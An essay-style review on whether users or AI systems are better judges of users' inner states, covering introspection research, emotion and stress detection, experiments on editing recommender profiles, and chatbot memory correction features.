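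In a second family of explanations, a person's mental states and her beliefs about them are partly the same thing, so she doesn't need evidence to connect them. Sydney Shoemaker argued that for a rational person with the right concepts, part of believing that it is raining is believing that one believes it. He thinks no rational person could lack this self-knowledge, because she would then say things like "It's raining, but I don't believe that it is" and watch herself take an aspirin without realizing that she was in pain.

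Victoria McGeer argues that what a person says about herself helps to make it true. Someone who says "I want to go to the beach" commits herself to acting accordingly, and then tends to do so. Moran (2001), in *Authority and Estrangement*, also thinks that a person does more than report expertly on her own mind. A woman who is asked whether she believes her job is worth keeping thinks about the job and makes up her mind. Moran thinks she is entitled to treat her conclusion as what she believes, because it is up to her to form her beliefs in light of reasons.

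This gives users a strong claim to judge their own commitments. If the assistant's note reads "intends to quit" and the user replies that she has decided to stay, her reply may do more than report her intention, since people form intentions by deciding. But as Nishi Shah and David Velleman pointed out, thinking a question over can create a new belief instead of revealing the old one. Her reply may therefore settle what she intends from today but be weak evidence of what she intended last month, when the assistant drew its inference. The argument also doesn't apply to tiredness, because nobody becomes rested by concluding that she has good reason to be. Moran himself says that sensations raise quite different issues.

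Donald Davidson tried to explain first-person authority through the way people understand one another's speech. In a 1984 essay that Davidson (2001) reprinted in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, he considers himself saying "Wagner died happy", and argues roughly as follows:

1. Speaker and listener both know that the speaker holds this sentence to be true.
2. The speaker knows what he means by it.
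3. So the speaker knows which belief he has expressed.
4. The listener has to work out what the words mean from the situation and from whatever else he knows about the speaker, and may get this wrong.

Davidson's argument depends mostly on the second step, which he defends by imagining two people who share no language and are trying to communicate. The speaker can only use the same sounds consistently for things that both of them can see. If he does, his words mean roughly what he intends, and there is no further standard by which he could be generally wrong about them. Anyone who interprets a speaker must therefore presume that he usually knows what he means. Davidson allows that other people's evidence can overturn what someone says about his own attitudes, but he thinks the person's word keeps a special weight even then.

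Fricke, in *Davidson y la autoridad de la primera persona* (2007), objects that Davidson's account explains only the part of first-person authority that comes from people using words differently. Imagine an assistant that had read ten years of a woman's messages and used every word exactly as she does. On Davidson's account she would have almost no advantage over it, yet she would still seem to know her own beliefs in a way that it does not. Davidson also assumes that she knows which sentences she holds true, and someone who is fooling herself about burnout may be wrong about that. His argument still supports a narrower but useful conclusion, that if she wrote "I'm burnt out" in March, she is the best authority on whether she meant a syndrome or a bad week.

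These reasons for trusting a self-report do not apply when the person got it from someone else. The Stanford entry describes Kate, whose therapist tells her she distrusts her mother. She believes him, but he is mistaken. Although her statement "I distrust my mother" is in the first person, it has no more authority than the therapist's guess. Likewise, if a user agrees with a note only because the assistant wrote it, her agreement adds no evidence that the note is correct.

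### Where self-knowledge fails

Psychologists have found the clearest failures of self-knowledge in people's explanations of their own behaviour. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% chose the pair on the far left. The shoppers said they had chosen on quality, and when the researchers asked whether position might have mattered, virtually all denied it. Nisbett and Wilson also argued that people's explanations of their own behaviour tend to match the guesses of outsiders who have only heard a description of the situation. If so, both groups are probably applying the same common-sense theories about why people do things.

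People can still know a good deal about themselves. The shoppers knew which pair they preferred and were wrong only about why. Wilson conceded in 2002 that when a person's conscious thinking does cause a response, she has privileged access to that cause.

In an experiment published in *Science* in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After each choice, the experimenter handed over a photograph, supposedly the chosen one, and on some trials asked for the reasons. On 3 of the 15 trials, he used sleight of hand to give participants the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 13% of these trials, and in no more than 26% even when counting everyone who later claimed to have suspected something. The others explained a choice they had not made, and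 some cited details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. The researchers named the effect *choice blindness*.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) found something similar with moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They gave 160 people a questionnaire on a clipboard that secretly reversed the wording of two statements after the participants had rated them. When the participants read their answers back, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued for the reversed position.

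People hold few preferences more weakly than which of two strangers is more attractive, so the photograph experiment probably exaggerates how easily people lose track of what they want. The moral questionnaire is harder to dismiss. In both experiments, participants failed to notice that a record of their preference or opinion was false, but neither experiment shows that they were wrong about their views at the time they gave them. An assistant relies on users to notice such errors when it shows them a list of their preferences and waits for objections.

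In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people are often also wrong about what they are experiencing right now. For example, many people believe they see a wide area clearly at any moment, although vision is sharp only in a small region around the point they are looking at. He also describes his wife telling him that he seems angry about having to do the dishes. He honestly tries to find the anger in himself and can't, but he concludes that he is wrong and that she reads his face better than he introspects.

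The dishes story closely resembles the burnout dispute, but it is an anecdote, and it assumes that Schwitzgebel was angry. He counts himself as angry because of how he looked and behaved, but someone else could say that he only looked angry. Experts who study introspection together can remain similarly divided. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel wrote a book examining one person's reports of her momentary experiences, and at the end Hurlburt was still optimistic about such reports and Schwitzgebel was still sceptical.

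A fair comparison needs a measure that doesn't rely on people's ratings of themselves or on other people's ratings of them. Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, tried to provide one for personality traits. She had 165 people rate themselves, had four friends and up to four strangers rate each of them, and then tested the participants in the laboratory. To measure anxiety, she had them give a stern experimenter a speech about what they liked and disliked about their bodies, after being told that experts would evaluate it. Coders then watched the videos and recorded nervous movements of the hands and mouth (*Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge*, National Humanities Center, 2010).

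| Trait | Whose ratings matched the laboratory measure better? |
|---|---|
| Anxiety, self-esteem | The person's own |
| Assertiveness, talkativeness | No difference |
| Intelligence, creativity | The friends' |

Vazire's explanation is that anxiety and self-esteem are mostly internal, so friends can't see them well, while people have too much at stake to judge their own intelligence accurately. She wrote for the Association for Psychological Science that self-ratings of intelligence and similar traits had almost no relationship to reality, since some people rated themselves too high and others too low. Friends were too generous to nearly everyone but still ranked people in roughly the right order. She had also expected friends to judge outward behaviour better than people judge their own, but neither the laboratory results nor an earlier study, Vazire and Mehl's *Knowing Me, Knowing You*,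 supported this. In the earlier study, participants carried a recorder that sampled the sounds of their daily lives for four days. They and the people close to them were about equally accurate overall, though participants knew better how much they argued and the others knew better how often participants went to class.

The anxiety result is good evidence for trusting users about their feelings. People's own ratings were more accurate than observers' ratings, even though the test scored visible nervousness, which should have favoured observers. The implications for burnout are less clear. Like anxiety, burnout is partly internal, but a clinician or an ambitious employee may badly want not to have it.

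### How well do machines do?

Much of the software that infers emotions from faces assumes that each basic emotion has its own expression. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence for this and found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but not often enough for anyone to infer the emotion from the expression with confidence. According to Barrett, people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry. They also scowl when they concentrate or hear a bad joke.

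Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose someone is angry 5% of the time, scowls 30% of the time when angry, and scowls 5% of the time otherwise. Then

$$P(\text{angry} \mid \text{scowl}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.30}{0.05 \times 0.30 + 0.95 \times 0.05} = 0.24$$

A system that detected every scowl perfectly and labeled each one as anger would be wrong about three times in four. A better camera wouldn't reduce these errors, but information about the situation might.

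Smartwatches have a similar problem, which is easy to miss because they do so well in the laboratory. *Extending Stress Detection Reproducibility* (2025) used a consumer Garmin watch to detect when people were doing stressful mental arithmetic. The model reached an AUC of up to 0.961 on people whose data it had not seen in training. But it learned to predict whether people were doing the task, so a participant who enjoyed the arithmetic would still count as stressed.

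Siepe and colleagues compared students' own reports in daily life with data from a different Garmin watch, including Garmin's own stress score. When a student's reported stress rose by one standard deviation, the watch's stress score rose by only 0.026 standard deviations. The corresponding figures were 0.082 for tiredness and 0.26 for sleep. Beyond what the time of day explained, reported stress explained about 0.1% of the variation in the watch's stress score.

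The watch may be working properly. Excitement raises the heart rate just as dread does, and Siepe and colleagues cite a study in which stress scores rose after a vaccination even in people who reported no side effects. Garmin keeps its formula secret, and 57% of the raw scores fell in the range it labels "no stress". In *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (2025), plain heart rate tracked reported stress better than Garmin's score did, which also suggests a problem with the formula. The students' answers had weaknesses too. The survey measured stress with a single question, and most answers were near the bottom of the scale. The project also excluded students with moderate or severe depression, so the study provides little evidence about serious distress. But it gives no reason to let a watch like this one overrule someone who says she is calm.

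Language models have much more information to use, because people write about what happened to them and how they took it. Katja Schlegel, Nils Sommer and Marcello Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five standard tests of emotional intelligence, in which the test-taker reads about a fictional character's situation and judges, for example, what the character is most likely to feel. The models averaged 81% correct, compared with 56% for the people in the original studies. They evidently have excellent general knowledge of emotions. But a fictional character has no feelings beyond those the answer key specifies, while a real person may feel something less expected, such as relief at a cancelled holiday.

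Results with real people are more modest, at least for personality. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025), Jianfeng Zhu, Ruoming Jin and Karin Coifman gave models transcripts of 555 interviews and compared the models' ratings with the speakers' own questionnaire scores. The highest correlation for any trait was 0.27. Heinrich Peters, Moran Cerf and Sandra Matz (2024) got an average correlation of about 0.44 when they had a chatbot steer the conversation towards personality, roughly twice the figure for an ordinary assistant. For comparison, Connelly and Ones (2010), in *An other perspective on personality*, combined many earlier studies and found that friends' ratings correlated with people's own at 0.39 to 0.51, depending on the trait.

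Newer models would probably do better than these, since large amounts of behavioural data already helped much simpler ones. Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell (2015) predicted people's personality scores from their Facebook likes with an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.49 for a friend's rating, though the friends were at a disadvantage because they answered only ten questions. But all of these correlations measure agreement with what people say about themselves, so even a perfect correlation would show only that a system can reproduce people's answers to a questionnaire.

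### Learning from self-reports, then overruling them

To check whether a system is right about someone's feelings, its developers need a ground truth, but every source of one has a flaw. Montag, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe the two usual sources in *The Emotion Labeling Problem in Affective Computing Research*. Developers can have outsiders label a face, but then a mourner who hides her grief behind a smile is recorded as happy. Or they can ask the person in the picture, who may lack insight into her own feelings. Montag and colleagues suggest comparing the two kinds of label and also studying the brain.

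Researchers can identify a pattern of brain activity as pain only by first matching it with what people say about their pain, so brain measurements don't avoid the problem. The philosopher Alvin Goldman calls the general difficulty the problem of calibration. For some states, researchers can check introspection only with more introspection or with instruments calibrated against it.

So developers mostly use self-reports, and the trouble starts when they then let the system overrule one. Let $t$ be a person's true level of burnout, $s = t + e$ what she reports on a questionnaire, with error $e$, and $x$ the data that the system sees. A model that learns to predict $s$ from $x$ as well as possible will output

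$$\mathbb{E}[s \mid x] = \mathbb{E}[t \mid x] + \mathbb{E}[e \mid x]$$

If the errors are random, the last term is zero. The model then averages out thousands of people's mistakes and bad days, and it can be more accurate than any one report. But suppose burnt-out clinicians tend to understate their burnout by two points. The model will then also understate it by two points for people with similar data. It can correct careless answers, but it will reproduce any denial that is common among the people it was trained on, and denial is the main reason to overrule a user. This applies to the smartwatch model that Ayres and colleagues trained on clinicians' questionnaire answers.

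Overruling a person's self-report with such a model can still make sense when the model predicts a more accurate self-report. A burnout questionnaire, for example, asks about specific experiences, such as how often someone feels drained by the end of a shift. A person may answer those questions accurately and still say "I'm fine" when her assistant brings up burnout. A model that predicts her questionnaire score then estimates what she would say if asked more carefully.

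Testing the system against self-reports has another limitation. If the model's errors are unrelated to the person's errors, the correlation $r_{ms}$ between model and self-report is the product of how well each of them tracks the truth:

$$r_{ms} = r_{mt} \times r_{st}$$

If the measured agreement between a person's reports and a model's output is 0.40, the reports might correlate 0.8 with the truth and the output 0.5, or the other way round. The agreement is the same in both cases, so it cannot show which is more accurate.

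A third source can help show which is the better judge. Suppose a colleague's ratings correlate 0.6 with the truth, and their errors are unrelated to the person's or the model's. If the person is the better judge, the colleague's ratings will correlate $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$ with hers and $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.30$ with the model's. If the model is better, the figures swap. The method fails when the errors are related, for example because the person hides her distress from both the colleague and the model, or because a clinician's rating rests on what the patient said. Outcomes such as sick leave are more independent, but they are not inner states. Youyou and colleagues used outside outcomes and found that predictions from likes were more accurate than people's own personality scores for a few of them, including substance use. That is better evidence for the machine than any amount of agreement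 with questionnaires, but it shows skill at predicting behaviour rather than at judging inner states.

### Who is better placed, state by state

Who should have the last word is a separate question from who is more accurate. Some philosophers attribute to Wittgenstein the view that first-person authority is largely a social practice. If a man says he believes that it's raining, "No, you don't" is normally not an acceptable reply, whatever the evidence. A user might likewise have the right to decide what her own assistant records about her moods, even if the assistant judged them better. Supporters of a proposal called affective sovereignty would give people the final say over what their emotions are. Conversely, a pilot may be right that she feels rested, and the airline may still ground her after too many hours on duty.

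Razinsky (2023), in *Better than they know themselves?*, rejects the whole contest. He accepts that algorithms can outperform people's knowledge of themselves, but says that self-understanding is a different kind of thing, an ongoing effort to make sense of one's own life, with blind spots that are part of being a person. This is a good reason not to say that a system knows someone better than she knows herself. It doesn't help an assistant that has to decide whether a particular sentence about her is true. For that, the evidence favours different judges for different states:

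| Inner state | Who is better placed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Present feeling | The person, by a wide margin | She has the feeling. Faces and pulse rates fit too many different feelings. She may still give hers the wrong name. |
| Belief | The person | She can settle what she thinks by considering the question. Her behaviour may reveal an older belief that she would disown. |
| Desire or intention | The person, for what she wants or plans now | Deciding is how she forms an intention. People are worse at predicting what will make them happy. |
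| Cause of her behaviour | The person if she acted on a conscious reason, otherwise possibly the system | She tends to guess from common-sense theories. A system with long records can compare many occasions. |
| Trait | The person for anxiety and self-esteem, friends for intelligence and creativity | Others can't see inner traits well, and people have too much at stake in flattering ones. A system needs a lot of behavioural data to match a friend. |
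| Clinical condition | A clinician who has heard her account | Diagnosis needs symptoms that only she can report, and also a judgment of their pattern, duration and severity. |

The table covers states at the time of asking, and the person's advantage shrinks as time passes. If the woman says in June that she was only tired in March, she is relying on memory. The assistant may have the messages she wrote in March, while she was having the feeling. Those messages are her testimony too, and where they clearly describe how she felt, they are probably better evidence than her memory in June.

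"Feels burnt out at work" also contains several claims. It describes a feeling, suggests that work is the cause, and uses a word that can refer to a syndrome. Suppose she replies during that week that she is just tired, because of the heat and not the job. The assistant has good reason to believe that she feels tired. It has less reason to believe her about the heat, and could check whether her tired messages come on hot days or on working days. Neither her reply nor the dates of her messages can show whether she has the syndrome.

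## Does letting people edit their profile make it more accurate?

When the woman changes "feels burnt out at work" to "was tired in the second week of March", her assistant's notes may become more or less accurate. Researchers can't easily test which, because they have nothing independent to check the edited note against. Edits to interests are easier to test. News and film sites infer what people like from what they click and rate. If an edit makes someone's profile more accurate, her recommendations should improve, and researchers can measure that. The early experiments found that editing often made recommendations worse, even though people ought to be good judges of their own interests, which are close to desires.

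### Early experiments with news

In *User Involvement in Automatic Filtering*, Wærn (2004) studied people who could view and edit the profile a news filter had built for them. *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems* (Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues, 2007) reports her findings that editing could improve incomplete or poor profiles but typically harmed good ones, and that people could not tell which kind they had.

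A person could produce this pattern while editing every profile with the same skill. Suppose she deletes 60% of the wrong entries in a profile and, by mistake, 10% of the right ones. If the profile has 50 right and 50 wrong entries, she removes 30 errors and loses 5 good entries. If it has 90 right and 10 wrong, she removes 6 errors and loses 9 good entries. More generally, let $p$ be the share of entries that are right, $h$ the rate at which she deletes wrong entries and $f$ the rate at which she deletes right ones. Her deletions remove more errors than good entries only if

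$$(1-p)\,h > p\,f, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \frac{p}{1-p} < \frac{h}{f}$$

With these invented rates, $h/f$ is 6, so she should stop deleting once about 86% of the profile is right, assuming that losing a correct entry is as bad as keeping a wrong one. As a system's inferences become more accurate, a user needs better judgment for her deletions to help.

Wærn's participants also had to wait for the next batch of news to see what their changes had done. Ahn and colleagues thought this delay might be the problem, and that people would learn to edit well if they saw the results at once. They built a news site called YourNews to test this. It recorded which articles a reader opened, picked out the 100 most heavily weighted words in them, and recommended new articles that used the same words. Readers could see these words, with the most important in larger type. They could remove a word with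 a click or type in a new one, and the list of recommended articles changed immediately.

Ten graduate students tested the site by playing analysts who had to collect material for two reports, one on school shootings in the United States and one on contaminated food. Each student used the editable version for one topic and a version with the same recommender but a hidden profile for the other. In each of two sessions, they spent 15 minutes on each topic. Annotators had rated every article the students saw for relevance to the topic.

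Editing made the results worse on every measure of performance. With the editable profile, 75% of the articles that students picked for their reports were relevant, compared with 87% with the hidden one. Their reports also covered fewer of the main events, 60% instead of 75% for contaminated food and 71% instead of 78% for school shootings. In the second session, the share of the site's top-ranked articles that were relevant was above 90% without editing and significantly lower with it.

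The student who made the most edits, removing 15 keywords from the school-shootings profile and adding one, got the worst results, with only 30% of the top 20 recommendations relevant. Two students who changed nothing on the same topic got 94% and 100%. Ahn and colleagues fitted a straight line to the number of edits and the quality of the recommendations, and it fitted best when they counted each removal as four additions. They took this as some evidence that removing a keyword did about four times as much harm as adding one. The estimate is very rough because there were only five students per topic, and one of them made 15 of the 20 removals for school shootings.

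### Why deleting a word does so much harm

It is still plausible that removals do more harm, because of how such a profile works. YourNews stored both the profile and each article as a list of weighted words. Let $u_i$ be the weight of word $i$ in the profile and $a_i$ its weight in an article. Before adjusting for age, the site scored each article by cosine similarity:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i u_i a_i}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert a \rVert}$$

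The numerator is large when the article uses the words that matter in the profile, and the denominator corrects for the overall size of the two lists. Deleting a word sets its $u_i$ to zero, so every article that uses the word loses that part of its score.

Suppose a profile contains "school" with a weight of 3 and "shooting" and "police" with a weight of 2 each. One article covers the police response to a school shooting and uses all three words equally. Another is about school football and uses "school" and "football" equally. The reader finds that "police" and "shooting" also bring up ordinary crime stories, so she deletes them one after the other:

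| Words left in the profile | Score of the school-shooting article | Score of the football article |
|---|---|---|
| school, shooting, police | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| school, shooting | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| school | 0.58 | 0.71 |

After two reasonable-looking deletions, the site recommends football to someone researching shootings. A real profile has up to 100 words, so one deletion usually matters less than it does here, but 15 deletions could easily have this much effect. A badly chosen addition tends to do less harm because all the words the site has learned stay in the profile, and an unusual word affects only the few articles that contain it.

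The example also points to a problem with asking people to correct keywords at all. "Police" is in the profile because the word was common in articles the reader opened. She may reasonably take it to mean that she is interested in the police, and delete it because she isn't. Deleting it would make the recommendations worse, even though she is right about her own interests.

YourNews has other limitations as a test of whether people can correct a system's profile of them. The researchers assigned the two topics, and none of the students was particularly interested in either. The experiment therefore tested whether students could tune a news feed to an assignment, and hardly tested whether they knew their own interests.

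The scoring may also have exaggerated the harm. It counted an article as relevant even if the student had already read the same story elsewhere, and students complained about repeats. Ahn and colleagues suspect that some students edited their profiles to push familiar stories down the list, which would have lowered the measured precision while giving them what they wanted. Some students may also have edited their profiles because their recommendations were already bad.

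A companion experiment was slightly less discouraging. In Wongchokprasitti and Brusilovsky's *NewsMe* (2007), 20 students could sort articles into a list to follow and a list to avoid, and change the lists later. Their recommendations did not differ significantly in quality from those of a version without these controls. Few students changed their lists. In the second of three stages, the two who made the most changes had the worst recommendations for their topics, but two people are too few to support much of a conclusion.

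### Favourable results

People had done better with a related task a decade earlier. Some search engines offer *relevance feedback*: the searcher marks documents as useful, and the engine adds words from those documents to the query. In an experiment described in Koenemann's *Supporting Interactive Information Retrieval Through Relevance Feedback* (1996), 64 novices used versions that differed in how much they could see and control the added words. The textbook *Modern Information Retrieval* reports that people who could see the suggested words and choose among them did significantly better than people without relevance feedback. People who had relevance feedback but couldn't choose the words fell in between, whether or not they could see them. Ahn and colleagues report a 15% gain from seeing and changing the words.

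These searchers were correcting a single query, unlike the students who used YourNews. Someone looking for articles on a subject can usually tell whether a suggested word belongs to it, without having to judge whether the word describes a lasting interest.

*Hypothetical Recommendation* (Schaffer, Höllerer and O'Donovan, 2015) came closer to testing self-knowledge, because people edited profiles of their own taste in films. The 129 participants, recruited online, imported films and ratings from services such as Netflix and rated the resulting recommendations. They then added or deleted films or changed old ratings, and rated a new set of recommendations. One group saw the recommendations change after every edit, and the other saw the new ones only at the end.

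Deleting films helped only the people who saw the effect immediately. Among those who had started with poor recommendations, each deletion reduced the error in the system's predicted ratings by more than 4% on average. Schaffer and colleagues think that people spotted a bad recommendation, used the interface to trace it to a film in their profile, and removed that film. For everyone else, deletions were useless or slightly harmful. Adding films helped both groups. Changing old ratings, the most common kind of edit, did little, partly because most people moved a rating by no more than one star.

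As in Wærn's study, the starting point mattered. Schaffer and colleagues interpret their data as showing that the error fell by 6.7% for people whose first recommendations were poor and rose by 1.1% for people whose first recommendations were good. Some of this may be chance, since unusually bad recommendations tend to look better the second time regardless of any edits to the profile. The estimate for deletions is also uncertain, because it comes from 21 people in the group with live feedback and the analysis left out anyone who had made too few edits.

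YourNews also had live feedback, but its users still did badly. People may be better at judging a film they have seen than a weighted keyword, or they may edit better when the interests are their own. The two experiments differ in both respects, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

Ahn and Brusilovsky returned to editable profiles for personalised search in 2015, working with Shuguang Han and using an interactive visual display of the profile. *Bridging Personalization and Control in Scientific Personalized Search* (Mysore, Dhanania and colleagues, 2024) presents a search engine for research papers that lets users edit the profile it builds from their past papers. After users edited their profiles, 82% of the relevant papers appeared among the top 20 results, up from 75%.

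That is a useful gain, but the conditions were nearly ideal. Only two people did the editing, both members of the research team, and they worked on queries the model had selected as likely to benefit from personalisation. They were also standing in for the researchers whose profiles they edited, so the result shows that knowledgeable people can use the controls, but not that users know their own interests better than the system does.

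### Profiles written by language models

Language models can give a user ordinary sentences about her interests to correct, such as "enjoys slow psychological thrillers", instead of a list of weighted words. This removes much of the trouble with "police", because she can judge whether a sentence about her interests is true. But a recommender may not use the sentence the way she expects.

*Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a system in which one language model summarises a person's reviews and another uses the summary to predict how many stars she would give each film. Users could in principle correct the summary and get different recommendations. In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, Mamie and van den Bergh (2026) rebuilt the system and found its predictions about as good as originally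 reported. They then changed a profile from a fan of romantic comedies to a fan of crime and mystery, and compared the predicted ratings of 330 romance, action and crime films.

The edit raised the predicted ratings of all three genres by about the same amount. Crime films moved up the ranking by only about 4 places in 330, which could easily have been chance. Mamie and van den Bergh also altered the model's internal activity directly, until it resembled that of a model given a crime fan's profile. Crime films then moved by at most 0.2 places.

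The researchers trace the failure to the model's training, which taught it to predict star ratings for films that people had already chosen to watch and review. For that task, the model used the profile mainly to estimate how high a person's ratings run in general, and hardly matched it to the content of the films. When they mixed one film that a user had liked with 99 that she had never rated, the model ranked the liked film barely above the middle. An older method, trained to rank films instead of predicting stars, placed it at about the 81st percentile on average. A user of the rebuilt system could save a correction to her profile and still get the same films in almost the same order.

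Other systems do respond to edits, at least in simulations. *SteerEval* (2026) finds that several ways of changing a written profile all shift the recommendations to some extent. Having a language model rewrite the whole profile may work best, because it leaves no old sentence to contradict the new one, but rewriting everything would be the most laborious way for a person to edit. Similar contradictions could arise in an assistant's memory. If the woman adds "I'm not burnt out" but leaves five older notes about exhaustion in place, the assistant may go by the older notes.

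Researchers often run such tests without any users. *TEARS* (2024) simulates large and small corrections to a profile. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) uses two language models to judge whether an edit to a shopper's preferred colours or categories left the rest of the profile unchanged, which it did in at least 98% of cases. These tests are sensible checks that the controls work, but they don't measure whether editing makes a profile more accurate. The researcher decides what the simulated user wants, which makes every correction right by definition, and then scores the system on whether it complies.

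Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Authoring the Self*, tested written profiles with users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, used people's ratings to summarize their recent tastes, long-term tastes and dislikes. For eight weeks, 1,775 active users could read and edit their summaries. Of these, 216 made at least one edit.

The people who edited their summaries kept nearly two-thirds of the sentences about films they had long enjoyed, but deleted or completely rewrote more than half of those about what they disliked. Yet when the researchers checked a sample of 100 sets of summaries, 98% accurately described the groups of films they were based on. A summary can describe someone's ratings correctly and still be wrong about their taste. One user said they rated films after watching them with other people, so the ratings partly reflected who they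 were with.

According to one summary, the user tended to dislike films with strong female characters. The user replaced this with "Reality TV is garbage". The inference may well have been a silly one based on a few low ratings, but many people would delete such a statement even if it were true.

The MovieLens experiment could not test whether the edits improved recommendations, because Sun and colleagues did not connect the summaries to the recommender. People who edited their summaries logged in more, rated more films and changed more of their old ratings than people who did not. They had also tended to use the site more beforehand. Sun and colleagues adjusted for this, but the study had no control group, and people who choose to edit a profile probably differ from others in ways that past activity does not capture.

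Meta has deployed a system on Instagram and Facebook that lets people edit the interests its recommender uses. The system, described in *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026), shows people some of the interests it has inferred, such as reality TV, and they can remove these or add others. Their edits take precedence over anything the system infers later. In a review, 393 users rated about 88.5% of the displayed interests as accurate.

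When users rejected an interest, the most common reason (41%) was that they had watched such content without being interested in it. In another 29% of rejections, the interest had been temporary, so the inference may have been right when the system made it.

The edits affect what people see. On average, users got a matching video on the same day for about 80% of the interests they had just added. Some of those videos would have appeared anyway. In a randomised experiment, switching off the parts of the system that promote added interests reduced same-day delivery by 33.5 percentage points.

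It is less clear that users then got videos they preferred. They liked 11.55% of the videos that matched an interest they had declared, compared with 9.90% of their other recommendations. But they also skipped the matching videos within three seconds 1.6 percentage points more often, and spent 10% less time on each. Perhaps people declare interests they would like to have; for example, someone might add painting but keep watching football. Or the system may be worse at choosing painting videos for someone who has never watched any. Guo and colleagues compared videos that also differed in many other ways, so their figures are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

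### Accuracy, satisfaction and felt control

A developer who asks whether editing "works" may mean any of three outcomes. *Accuracy* is how well the profile, or the recommendations based on it, fits the person's actual interests. *Satisfaction* is how much she likes the system. *Felt control* is how much influence she believes she has over what the system does. Higher satisfaction or felt control doesn't show that accuracy has improved, though both are easier to measure because surveying people is easier than checking their profiles.

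In the YourNews experiment, accuracy fell when students could edit their profiles, but they rated their experience at 3.9 out of 5 with the editable version and 3.4 with the other. Their ratings for felt control were 3.25 and 2.90. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the students may not have preferred the editable version. But there was no sign that they had noticed the drop in accuracy, and their confidence in the system's ability to find useful information was the same for both versions. Ahn and colleagues suggest that the students could not tell good recommendations from bad ones, as Wærn's participants could not tell good profiles from bad ones. If so, live feedback could not have taught them much.

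Schaffer and colleagues found a similar gap. People who saw the recommendations change as they edited thought accuracy had risen by 16%, although the actual error had not changed on average. This perceived increase was not quite statistically significant ($p = 0.075$). People who edited without live feedback reported almost no change. Live feedback therefore seems to help some people find the entry that is causing trouble, and to persuade people in general that their edits have worked.

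Feeling in control is also different from having control. Students told Ahn and colleagues that they felt more in control with the editable profile, but many were frustrated that adding or removing words did not change the recommendations more. With a system like the one Mamie and van den Bergh rebuilt, users might not even notice that editing doesn't work, because predicted ratings still change after an edit.

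Satisfaction and a sense of control still matter. If a woman dislikes having reality TV in her profile, she benefits from removing it even if she keeps watching it. But a developer who wants to know whether corrections are true needs to measure accuracy separately. For interests, the developer could offer people a mix of items chosen with the edited and unedited profiles, without revealing which profile each item came from, and see which they prefer some weeks later. That would be fairer than asking them right after an edit, when they know which profile they have just changed.

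### When editing helped

Taken together, these experiments suggest that editing is most likely to improve a profile under four conditions:

- The profile was poor to begin with. This is typical of new users and of people whose tastes have changed. When a profile is already good, a careless deletion is likely to remove something useful.
- The person could judge what she was editing. People did well with words for a current search and with films they had seen. They did badly with keywords whose role in the system they couldn't see.
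- She could see what the edit did. Live feedback made deletions useful for people with poor film recommendations, though it did not rescue YourNews.
- The recommender used the edit in the way she intended. A written profile makes this look more likely than it is.

The evidence for the first three comes mostly from small studies. Edits appear to help poor profiles and harm good ones, but this pattern could partly be a statistical artefact. Adding information seems safer than deleting it. If accuracy is the only concern, a system could keep the old entry but give it less weight, and record the correction beside it. Some teaching systems go further and negotiate a change with the student. But if someone deletes an entry because it is private, keeping a copy for accuracy would defeat the purpose of deleting it.

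A note that someone "feels burnt out at work" meets some of these conditions. The woman can judge whether it is true, at least of this week, but she can't easily see what an edit does, because the effects may not appear for weeks. She may also want the note to be false, whereas people rarely have a strong wish to deny an interest in thrillers or in news about school shootings. Experiments on such interests therefore probably overstate how reliable her corrections would be.

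## What do chatbots do with a user's correction?

When the woman in the burnout example tells her assistant that she was only tired that week, her reply can change the notes the assistant keeps about her. It can also change what the model infers about her while it composes an answer, which happens in the model's internal activity and may leave no note. If the company trains on her chats, her reply can also help shape how later models treat other people. A correction can work in one of these ways and fail in another, and she can check only the notes.

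### Editing the notes

By late 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each let at least some users read and change the chatbot's memory. Anthropic rebuilt Claude's memory in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026). Google added a "Memory summary" to Gemini in November. Ellis (2026) describes it as a single window in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*. It is officially for adults in the United States with a Google AI plan, but Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* that it also worked on a free account abroad.

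| Assistant | What the user sees | How she can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A summary, or a list of saved memories in the older version | Type a correction, or highlight a passage and correct it |
| Claude | A list of topics, each with a short file | Edit the file, or tell Claude during a chat |
| Gemini | A summary in one window | Edit or delete what it shows |

This makes it easier for users to correct inferences. An older help page, Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, explained how users could edit things they had asked Gemini to save, such as "I don't own a car". Those are the user's own statements, whereas a note like "feels burnt out at work" usually comes from the assistant.

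Deletion is less reliable than editing because the same information is often stored in several places. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that if the woman deletes a chat with Claude, the memories Claude drew from it remain until she deletes them separately. Claude's previous memory system removed deleted conversations from its summary, so people used to that system may think they have deleted a memory when they have deleted only the chat.

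Gemini can also draw on connected apps such as Gmail. In instructions that predate the Memory summary, Google told users that to make Gemini forget information from an app, they had to disconnect the app and delete every chat that mentioned the information. Otherwise, Gemini might still use an old chat or find the information in the app again.

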